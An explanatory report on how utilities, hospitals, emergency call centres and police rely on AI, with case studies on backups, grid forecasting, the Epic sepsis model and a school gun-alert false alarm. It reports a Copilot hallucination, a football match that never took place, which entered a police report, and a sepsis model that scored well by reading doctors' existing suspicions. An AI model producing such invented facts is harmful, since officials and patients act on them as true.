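The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to keep tested offline backups of firmware (the software built into devices), configurations and processes for all vital systems. It calls a copy that the operator has reason to trust "known-good". The most recent copy may not qualify. If an intruder altered a controller six weeks ago, every nightly backup since then contains the alteration. A utility that keeps only 30 days of backups would have no clean copy, so utilities should also store some older backups where nobody can change them.

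A complete backup of an AI model that runs on the operator's own equipment includes the model file, the software that runs it, its settings and alarm limits, and a record of the data behind it. The operator also needs spare hardware that can run the model. CISA highlights licensing servers because even a perfect copy of a program won't start if it must first contact a server that is unreachable.

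Customers usually can't copy a model that a provider hosts, but they can keep their instructions to the model, the documents it uses and a set of test questions with approved answers. These let them set up a replacement faster and test whether it is good enough. The fallback procedures, contact numbers and network diagrams should also be kept on paper, in a locked cabinet that the night shift can open.

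### Restoring service and restoring confidence

Technicians can show within minutes that a restored AI system accepts data and returns answers, but checking that the answers are right takes much longer. If managers treat the incident as over once the system is running again, staff may begin following its advice before anyone has checked that the advice is right.

After a simple power cut, engineers may have good reason to trust the model but no server to run it on. After drift, the server still works, but restoring the old model doesn't help because that is the model that failed. The chlorine tool would need new training data from the new reservoir. After an attack, engineers have to find out how the intruder got in before they reconnect a clean copy, or the intruder may return.

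The utility could restore the chlorine tool in this order:

1. Confirm the cause of the failure and repair it.
2. Load the trusted copy on isolated equipment and compare its hash with the paper record.
3. Run the saved test cases. A predictive model with the same software and settings should normally give the same outputs as before, so engineers investigate any difference. An LLM's answers may vary, so experts have to judge several runs.
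4. Feed it current readings while the crew continues to work by hand, and compare its estimates with tap samples.
5. Reconnect it with permission only to display estimates, and watch the network for connections that nobody approved.
6. Let staff use its recommendations again once a named engineer has accepted the results.

Sampling every four hours for a week gives 42 comparisons. If none shows a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 7 per cent. That may be acceptable if staff keep checking the tool's estimates, but it would be weak support for letting the tool control the pumps. The week also takes another 56 shifts of manual work if the utility still has to visit all 12 sites. Managers will therefore be under pressure to cut the trial short, which is harder to do if its length was agreed beforehand.

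The crew also needs to enter the readings it recorded on paper. Otherwise the model may treat the gap in the data as zero flow and produce bad estimates as soon as it is back in use.

### A drill for a plan that exists only on paper

The law firm Crowell reads CISA's advice as calling for drills and tabletop exercises in manual operation, rather than written plans alone. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a scenario. This is an easy way to find a missing telephone number, but it will not reveal a rusted valve handle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend periodically isolating all vital systems together rather than one at a time.

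The water utility could hold a 24-hour drill that begins on a Saturday night. Staff would know it was coming sometime that month. An independent safety observer could stop it at any time, and conventional safety devices would stay on throughout. The utility would try the drill at one site first, then at all 12.

The drill leader blocks the AI's accounts at 2 a.m. without telling the control room and times how long staff take to notice. The leader then bars staff from using the internet, the office network and the vendor's helpline. The supervisor has to find the paper plan, call in the crew and begin the site visits. Meanwhile, an engineer uses the offline backup to rebuild the AI system on spare equipment.

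Near the end of the drill, the leader gives the engineer a working but outdated copy of the model, labelled as the current one. The engineer should discover the difference by checking its hash or running the saved test cases. If the engineer reconnects it to the test network because it seems to work, the utility has a procedure for restoring service but lacks one for checking that the restored model can be trusted.

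The results might look like this:

| Plan | Drill |
| --- | --- |
| Staff notice the loss within 15 minutes | They noticed after 70 minutes, when a routine report was missing |
| A visit takes 40 minutes | It took 55, because two gates needed electronic passes |
| Manual work fills 8 shifts a day | It would fill 11 |
| Twelve trained people are available | Seven came, and three of those were also on the list for emergency pipe repairs |
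| The backup restores the AI in 6 hours | The software could not start without the vendor's licensing server |

The utility can fix the gates and the licence fairly quickly, but it can't find enough trained people in a week. Until it has them, it should promise to run fewer sites by hand, or keep the AI away from work that the available crew couldn't take over.

A 24-hour drill can't show whether the crew could continue for three months. Managers can estimate whether supplies and money would last by multiplying the day's use of fuel, test chemicals and overtime by 90 and comparing the totals with the utility's stock and budget. Fatigue is harder to predict. Repeating the drill for several days would give better evidence, but a small utility may be able to afford that only every few years.

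## Examples from electricity, water and hospitals

Like the invented water utility, real operators have had to choose how far to rely on AI. It helps to compare their systems by what data the AI gets, what it is allowed to do, who decides, and what happens when it fails. Operators and vendors tend to publish less about failure than about the other points, so readers often have to infer what would happen from how the system is built.

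### Forecasting demand on the power grid

A grid operator has to keep generation equal to demand at every moment. It forecasts demand for the coming hours and days so that power stations can start in time. Its staff also order switching, which means opening or closing the circuit breakers that connect lines and equipment. Unlike a forecast, a switching command acts directly on the grid, and a wrong one can black out a district at once.

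The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both use real-time operating data and update their forecasts every hour for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. Software averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff see the results on an internal website, so the tools only inform them.

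Averaging the forecasts of several models cancels some of their individual errors, but models trained on the same records can all be wrong about weather missing from those records. Staff find out fairly soon, because they can compare the forecast for 6 p.m. with the battery's actual charge at 6 p.m. Until then, the grid relies on reserve power stations, which operators keep available because any forecasting method can be wrong.

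A demand forecast that is accurate on average can still be well off on some days. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, had an average hourly forecast error of 1.73 per cent in January 2026, according to Smith and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (2026). But during a winter storm late that month, PJM expected demand to exceed its winter record of about 147 gigawatts, and demand stayed below 140. The forecast peak was therefore at least 5 per cent too high. *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, lists PJM's possible explanations, which include temperatures much milder than forecast.

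The monitor does not blame a machine-learning model. The error in the temperature forecast would have carried over to any model that used it, however well that model had learned the link between cold and demand. An operator choosing a forecasting model should therefore examine the model's errors on extreme days separately.

The direction of a forecasting error matters too. PJM conserved oil for peaks that turned out lower than expected, which was wasteful but safe. If it had underestimated demand by the same amount, it might have had too few power stations running.

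### Checking maintenance requests in California

Power companies have to ask permission before they take a line or generator out of service. The industry calls taking equipment out of service an outage, even if no customer loses power. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) checks these requests for much of the western United States, because two repairs that are harmless separately can overload another line if they happen at the same time.

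CAISO uses an LLM-based tool called Genie to help with the checking. Its vendor, Open Access Technology International (OATI), built it from several agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one that picks out important words in a request and others that look for similar past requests. The tool draws on old requests, operating procedures and CAISO's dictionary of technical terms. It can flag an anomaly, find a procedure or recommend a next step. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written for CAISO, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say that the tool's suggestions remain advisory and operators make the final decision.

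Genie runs in OATI's data centres, which already held CAISO's data, so CAISO did not have to send the data to another company. But OATI also supplies CAISO's outage management software, which Genie supports, so a failure at OATI could disable both at the same time.

CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the tool a pilot. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that it was in daily use by the time of an industry panel in Montreal in 2026. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so the results come from a company with a commercial interest. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day, which analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing, or some 3.4 minutes each. The tool analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, or less than a second each.

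Those figures compare a person's whole review with the software's part of it. Reviewers still have to read what the tool found, and Khuhro does not report how long they now take, how many faulty requests the tool misses, or what happens if no report arrives one night.

Latitude Media reports that the first measure CAISO chose was review time, which can fall because reviewers read only the requests the tool flags. If 14 of 700 requests a day contained a serious mistake and the tool flagged 90 per cent of them, reviewers working this way would let about ten faulty requests a week through this stage. Later checks may catch some, since many requests arrive 90 to 120 days before the work. CAISO could estimate how many faulty requests the tool misses by having analysts review a random sample without it.

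Someone at the Montreal panel asked how to test for events that a model misses. The panellists recommended comparing the model with older methods, testing each use and region separately, and keeping people involved as a backup. The first two suggestions are sound, but the third is the weakest because people in the experiments on automation bias were worst at noticing problems that the machine had not flagged.

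If Genie fails, analysts can go back to reviewing requests by hand, as they did until recently, but only if CAISO keeps enough people who know the work. Even then, they would have time to review a request for next month but not one for the next day.

### Why switching is different

Protective relays already make the fastest switching decisions. Operators make slower ones, such as load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. ERCOT suggests that LLMs could one day recommend load shedding during emergencies, though it calls its list of possible uses preliminary. It also warns in the same document that LLMs are not adapted to physical principles and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

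The second passage gives good reason to be wary of the first. CISA and its partners advise against using LLMs for safety decisions, and an operator who has two minutes to prevent a blackout has little chance to question a recommendation. An LLM that quickly finds the right emergency procedure would be more useful than one that recommends an action, because the operator can read the procedure directly.

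Unlike most other users of AI, grid operators can calculate the effects of many actions in advance. Conventional power-flow software works out how much current each line would carry after a breaker opens. Contingency analysis repeats the calculation for the loss of other lines and generators, to see whether the grid would survive a further failure. Khuhro reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have designed agents that use this software and rerun the analysis on each action the agents recommend.

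This is a much stronger check than asking a second LLM, but it depends on accurate data. If the records show an open breaker as closed, the agent and the calculation will both be wrong. PNNL's Alex Anderson told the panel that stale data could cause invalid answers and potentially cascading failures. The control room should run the calculation itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI for fast-moving emergencies, including wildfires and hurricanes, in the laboratory's operations centre (AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics and are meant to help operators make decisions. In a test centre, researchers can let a tool make a disastrous recommendation and study how operators respond.

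AI can also affect the grid from outside the control room by adjusting customers' equipment. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a study that modelled one very cold week in Europe. In the model, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. An error in one building is usually minor, and a caretaker can reverse it at the thermostat.

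The combined effect of many such systems is harder to control. RAND researchers also ran thousands of simulations in which they gave AI to a growing number of grid operators, and the whole grid began to perform worse. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those who had it. These simulations come from a working paper and do not show that real grids will behave this way, but they suggest that testing each tool alone is not enough.

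### Document search at a nuclear power plant

Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, uses AI much further from the equipment, to search documents. In November 2024 its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), announced the system, Neutron Enterprise, made by the start-up Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reports that it was said to be the first on-site deployment of generative AI at a US nuclear power plant.

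Atomic Canyon trained the underlying models on 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The models convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search for "pump vibration" can then find a report about a shaking pump, even if the report does not contain the word "vibration".

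PG&E installed the computing hardware first and planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later. In April 2025 it expected full deployment by the third quarter of that year. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025) quotes PG&E's Maureen Zawalick calling the system a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". She estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees. PG&E claims that the system cuts searches from hours to seconds (World Energy).

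On-site hosting suits this task because the system has to read sensitive plant documents, and PG&E can keep them on the premises. It does not make the answers more accurate. The system can still return an old version of a procedure or leave out a warning when it summarises a long report. It also uses optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text and can misread a digit. A technician who sees only the summary of a 1980s maintenance record may not notice that a pressure limit of 180 was misread as 130.

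Staff can prevent most such errors by opening the original page and checking in the plant's records system that it is the current version. This takes a few minutes, so the AI saves less time than a comparison of hours with seconds suggests. Omissions are harder to catch, because a technician who receives three relevant reports has no obvious reason to look for a fourth. If the AI stops working, staff can fall back on the same records system.

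Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the system could eventually play a more direct part in building and running nuclear plants. The Markup reports that some lawmakers and AI experts want more guardrails because of that possibility.

The UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators published a paper on such decisions in September 2024, two months before PG&E's announcement. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes it as the first joint statement of principles on AI by nuclear regulators from different countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper covers human and organisational factors, adding AI to existing plant systems, and managing AI systems according to their autonomy and the consequences of their failure.

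A system's autonomy does not determine how serious its errors could be. The search system has almost no autonomy, but a wrong answer about a safety valve could matter far more than one about the canteen. PG&E could therefore require staff to open the original document for any work on safety equipment and let them rely on a summary for routine administration. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, would not oblige PG&E to do so, because it carries a notice that it represents neither requirements nor guidance.

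### Cooling data centres and pumping drinking water

By 2018, Google was letting AI directly control the cooling systems in its data centres. In 2016, an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind had begun recommending settings, but operators found that reviewing and applying them took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes the system that replaced it.

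Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It chose the settings that should use the least energy within the safety limits and sent them to the data centre. The local control system checked the settings against the operators' limits again before applying them.

Google restricted the AI controlling its cooling to a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle, giving up some energy savings for reliability. The AI also discarded actions when its confidence in their predicted effects was too low. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time, and the system switched automatically if the AI failed. DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over several months. These are DeepMind's own figures, from buildings owned by its parent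 company.

Cooling meets the conditions for letting AI act within limits approved in advance, partly because thermometers show the result within minutes. Pumping drinking water into a storage tank can meet them too. Suppose a full tank holds 12 hours' supply and the utility lets AI choose when to pump, to take advantage of cheap electricity. If the tank falls to half full, a conventional float switch starts the pumps. The town still has six hours of water, which gives a crew time to respond if the pumps don't start.

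Water treatment is less suitable for AI control than filling tanks. Water can take hours to reach the far end of the pipes, and a standard laboratory test for harmful bacteria takes about a day, so people may have drunk the water by the time a bad result arrives. The utility can't undo that by restoring the previous dose of chlorine. It could let AI control the filling of tanks long before it had enough evidence to let AI set the chlorine dose, even though both involve the same kind of command to a pump.

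### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient record software, sells hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication. A high score can trigger an alert, and doctors and nurses then decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

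Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 per cent.

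If the researchers picked one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic's own documents had reported between 76 and 83 per cent. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
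| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model therefore detected 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and about one alert in eight was right. These figures overstate how much it could have helped, because doctors had often recognised the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the detected patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

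Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would only have reduced false alarms while increasing missed cases, or the reverse. It would not have made the model better at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it.

A sepsis model can look more accurate than it is by picking up on what doctors already suspect. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood test or antibiotics, the order appears in the record, and a model can learn to treat it as a sign of sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later tested Epic's model on about 77,000 further stays at Michigan. It ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they counted scores from the whole stay, but only 62 per cent when they used scores from before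 the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, the model did about as well as guessing.

Epic had changed the model by then. Ross (2022) reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company was revising the data the model used and adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before using it. This should help where patients differ from those in Epic's original data, but the new version may then perform differently in each hospital. The Michigan figures do not apply to the new version, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that it will work well at another.

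A hospital can first run the new version without showing staff its scores, as a plant would with a generator model, and evaluate only the scores it gave before doctors suspected sepsis. It should then check whether patients receive treatment sooner once staff can see the alerts, since an accurate alert doesn't help if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

If the model stops working, nurses can continue their regular observations and use a simple score based on pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure. They also need to do this while the model is working, because it missed two-thirds of the cases in the 2021 study.

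### Why the same precaution works better in some sectors

The table compares what happens after a mistake in each use of AI. The times are rough and depend on the site.

| Use of AI | Time before harm | Can staff undo the error? | Independent check | Who can take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting grid demand | Hours to days | Usually, at a cost | Actual demand | Operators, with reserve power stations |
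| Switching on the grid | Seconds to minutes | Power can return, but not always in time for those who need it | Power-flow calculation | Relays first, then operators |
| Searching nuclear documents | Until someone acts on the answer | Yes, before the work begins | The original document | Staff who know the records system |
| Cooling a data centre | Minutes | Usually | Thermometers | Conventional controls |
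| Dosing drinking water | Hours | Not after people drink it | Tap samples, some of them slow | A crew, if enough people are trained |
| Warning of sepsis | Hours | Only if treatment starts in time | Examination and blood tests | Nurses and doctors already on the ward |

How much authority AI should have depends on more than how quickly decisions are needed. Direct control was reasonable for cooling, which needs a decision every few minutes, because a thermometer measures exactly what the system is meant to control. Direct control would be reckless for sepsis, where doctors have hours to decide, because no single test gives an immediate and certain answer and the treatment can itself do harm.

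An independent check also has to give its result before the damage is done. The grid operator can calculate the effect of opening a breaker before opening it, so it makes sense to invest in accurate network data. The water utility may learn about bacteria a day late, so it makes sense to keep large safety margins and more than one barrier against infection.

Staffing differs just as much. A hospital has nurses on the ward, and its main problem is that 6,128 false alarms take time they need for other patients. The water utility's sites are unattended at night, so before it relies on AI there, it has to know who will come when the AI fails.

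## Examples from police work and emergency calls

An emergency call centre, like a hospital ward, has people on duty at all hours who can do the work without AI, but they have much less time than ward staff to question its output. A dispatcher may have a minute to work out whether a caller's husband has fainted or his heart has stopped, and a police officer may have only seconds to make a decision.

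### Advice for call centres and ambulance services

CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (March 2025) gives advice from SAFECOM and NCSWIC, two groups of US public-safety communications officials that work with CISA. The groups advise each call centre to write a plan for introducing AI, list the data it holds and how it uses that data, encrypt that data, and give access only to people who need it. They also suggest assessing AI's risks in the centre's plan for operating during a disruption, and say centres should prepare for attackers who use deepfakes or disguise where a call comes from.

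This advice covers data and continuity better than it covers people's decisions. The two groups call AI a "decision-support tool", but a centre still has to work out which decisions the tool may support and what staff should do when they disagree with it.

APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, began recruiting a working group in October 2025 to help write a standard on AI in call centres. In September 2026 it announced a partnership to put its call-handling protocols into software from the company GovWorx, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*. Managers comparing GovWorx with its competitors should keep that partnership in mind. For ambulance services, NASEMSO, the association of US state emergency medical officials, urges caution in *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), especially where AI helps write or analyse patient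 records.

### AI on the non-emergency line

Most call centres also answer administrative lines, where people report noise or ask about a towed car. When calls surge and the centre is short of staff, these callers compete with emergency callers for the same call takers. Jefferson County, Colorado, has used an AI assistant on its administrative line since December 2022, and it now handles up to 40 per cent of those calls, according to CISA. Charleston County, South Carolina, has an AI call taker named Matthew for its administrative lines and an online portal.

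In *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, Jefferson County centre deputy director Mike Brewer credits AI with improving his staff's quality of life and the centre's ability to meet national standards, despite "some technical hurdles". The benefit is plausible, since a call taker who isn't discussing a towed car can answer the next emergency sooner. However, the 40 per cent figure is a maximum, and it measures how much work the assistant takes on without showing how often it fails to recognise a caller in danger.

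Some people who call an administrative line need urgent help, because they rang the wrong number or don't realise that they have an emergency. Suppose an AI assistant answers 400 administrative calls a week and 1 per cent of the callers, or four a week, need urgent help. If it recognises 90 per cent of urgent calls, it would miss about 21 a year, or one every two and a half weeks.

The handover to a person should therefore not depend only on the assistant's judgement. A centre could set it up like this:

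- The caller can reach a person at any time by pressing a key or saying "emergency".
- The software transfers the call if it hears a phrase such as "can't breathe", or if it fails to understand two replies in a row.
- The call goes into the emergency queue, with a transcript on the call taker's screen, and the assistant stays on the line until someone answers.
- If the assistant stops working, the telephone system sends every call to staff.

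Before launch, employees can call in with scripted emergencies and measure how long it takes to reach a person. Some scripts should avoid words that obviously signal an emergency, because a caller who says her neighbour hasn't collected his post since Monday may be describing a death or a man lying injured on the floor.

AI can also remove a safeguard that people hadn't recognised. CISA reports that call takers in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, process calls 70 per cent faster with live AI translation because they no longer need an outside interpreter. For someone who is choking, the time saved could matter more than a perfect translation. But the interpreter was the only person on the line who understood both languages. If the software translates "he isn't breathing" as "he is breathing", the call taker may have no way to tell. Call takers can reduce this risk by asking the most important questions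 twice, in different words, and bringing in an interpreter if the answers conflict.

Hamilton County, Tennessee, uses AI as an extra check on emergency calls. Its software detects keywords that suggest a critical incident and alerts a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live. If the software misses a keyword, the call taker is still handling the call.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

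When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's ambulance service had a machine-learning model that analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. On recordings of past calls, it detected 84.1 per cent of arrests, more than the dispatchers had.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the model helped dispatchers on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Whenever the model suspected an arrest, a computer randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert. The researchers later used a national registry to identify which patients had been in cardiac arrest, and compared what dispatchers had done with and without the alert.

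| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model performed as well as it had on the recordings, detecting 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. The earlier tests had predicted the model's accuracy but not its effect on dispatchers.

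The alerts may still have helped, since a rough calculation from the counts puts their true effect on recognition anywhere between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

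Dispatchers also had a good reason to hesitate, because more than four in five alerts were false. If the dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have raised the number of such ambulances by 2.7 per cent. The increase could be justified for a condition that kills within minutes, unless the extra journeys delay help for other patients.

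The experiments on automation bias mostly found people accepting wrong advice, but in Copenhagen, dispatchers failed to act on 22 correct alerts. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model needs to raise fewer false alarms. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the model also gave no reasons for its alerts.

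The instructions may have made the choice harder than necessary. A dispatcher could either ignore an alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. Dispatchers could also have been told to ask the caller one more question, such as whether the patient's chest is rising normally, which would give them evidence that doesn't come from the model. The trial did not test this, but the model raised only about 12 alerts a day across the whole centre, so at 10 seconds each, the extra questions would take about two minutes a day.

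Reliability was another problem. The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only three-quarters of them because its servers were too small. It detected 85 per cent of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, so it would have flagged about 64 of every 100 across all calls. Dispatchers could not tell whether the model was running unless an alert appeared, so they had no reason to take the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no cardiac arrest. If a centre told its staff that AI was checking every call, they might start to do so.

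### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software that searches school camera images for guns flagged a 16-year-old who had a bag of crisps. He was waiting for a lift with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district uses the software, called Omnilert, to search images from thousands of cameras.

A reviewer at Omnilert also thought that the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The district's own reviewers corrected the mistake almost at once, but armed police came anyway. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

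| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him.

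The district intended its safety office to decide whether to call the police, but the alert went to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department. Most received it only for information. The principal opened it in a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in this way could make a user miss that the alert had been canceled. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

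The district had in effect left two routes to the police open, one through its safety office and one through the principal and the school's officer, and the cancellation closed only the first. A spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then said administrators were expected to work directly with the safety office, so the district seems to have been unsure of the rule. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, showing all alerts in the same app, and training staff twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training had taken place, because the district provided no attendance records.

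The police could also have caught the mistake in the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. If the school's officer or the precinct had asked whether the safety office had confirmed the alert, they would have learned that it had not.

Omnilert and the district's superintendent said at the time that the system had worked as designed, because it is supposed to flag possible guns for people to check. Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That is a fair reason to accept many false alerts, if canceling an alert reliably stops the response. The company now makes the same point, saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" in a statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

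The inspector general found that under 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. A lawyer for the students claims that the county gets 12 false alerts a day, which would be about 4,400 a year. If reviewers failed to catch one in 1,000 of those, officers would respond to a gun that did not exist about four times a year. Even sensitive software cannot find every real gun. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

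Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. They allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the student more than 10 minutes after the cancellation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while school officials say she didn't know about it. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. The court has not ruled on these claims.

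The student's grandfather believes race played a part, because the student is black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race. That finding doesn't settle whether people treat alerts about black students differently. The district could check this by comparing how often staff pass on false alerts about students of different races.

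### A football match that never took place

In Baltimore County, people had the right answer but failed to stop the response. Nobody at West Midlands Police in England seems to have checked a false answer until it was in an official report.

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, accepted a police recommendation to exclude the visiting fans. After public criticism, the group asked for the evidence in writing. In their report of 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United in November 2023.

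A police force's report cited a match that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary that someone at the force had told inspectors the claim came from Microsoft Copilot and was "an AI hallucination". Cooke also found that some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Senior officers approved the report, although a quick check of a fixture list could have revealed the mistake.

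The false match could not have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. But AI may have had some earlier influence. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a senior officer's letter to the advisory group on 10 October exaggerated the violence by Maccabi fans in Amsterdam the year before, and some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat those claims, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind.

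Several of the other errors probably had nothing to do with AI. The force reported that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The force also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police knew only of a Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Westminster Brief, the force consulted police in the Netherlands but not in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully.

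Banning Copilot would therefore have removed one error and left most of the others. Requiring a source for every claim, and having someone outside the planning team open each source, could have caught both kinds of error. The advisory group offered little protection because it accepted the recommendation before asking for better evidence. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge police evidence in politically sensitive cases.

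The force also failed to find out how the error had happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because staff had not told him about Copilot, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The use of Copilot was unauthorised, so a list of approved tools would not have revealed it, but logs of traffic to AI services might have.

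In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), which investigates complaints against the police, announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had by then left the post, along with three officers and a member of staff. It is examining an allegation that the staff member obtained false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

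### Leads and records in criminal cases

A false claim can also enter a criminal case when software suggests a suspect. Facial recognition compares a face in one picture with a database of photographs. If detectives search a million photographs for a shoplifter, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every 100,000, it will return about 10 innocent people. Even if the database includes the shoplifter and the software finds them, about 10 of the 11 matches will be wrong.

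The search is still useful, because detectives could never examine a million photographs themselves. But a line-up is a risky way to confirm the match. If detectives put one of the 11 in a line-up, a witness may well choose that person, since the software selected them for looking like the thief. Before making an arrest, detectives should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face, such as a work rota, a receipt or phone records.

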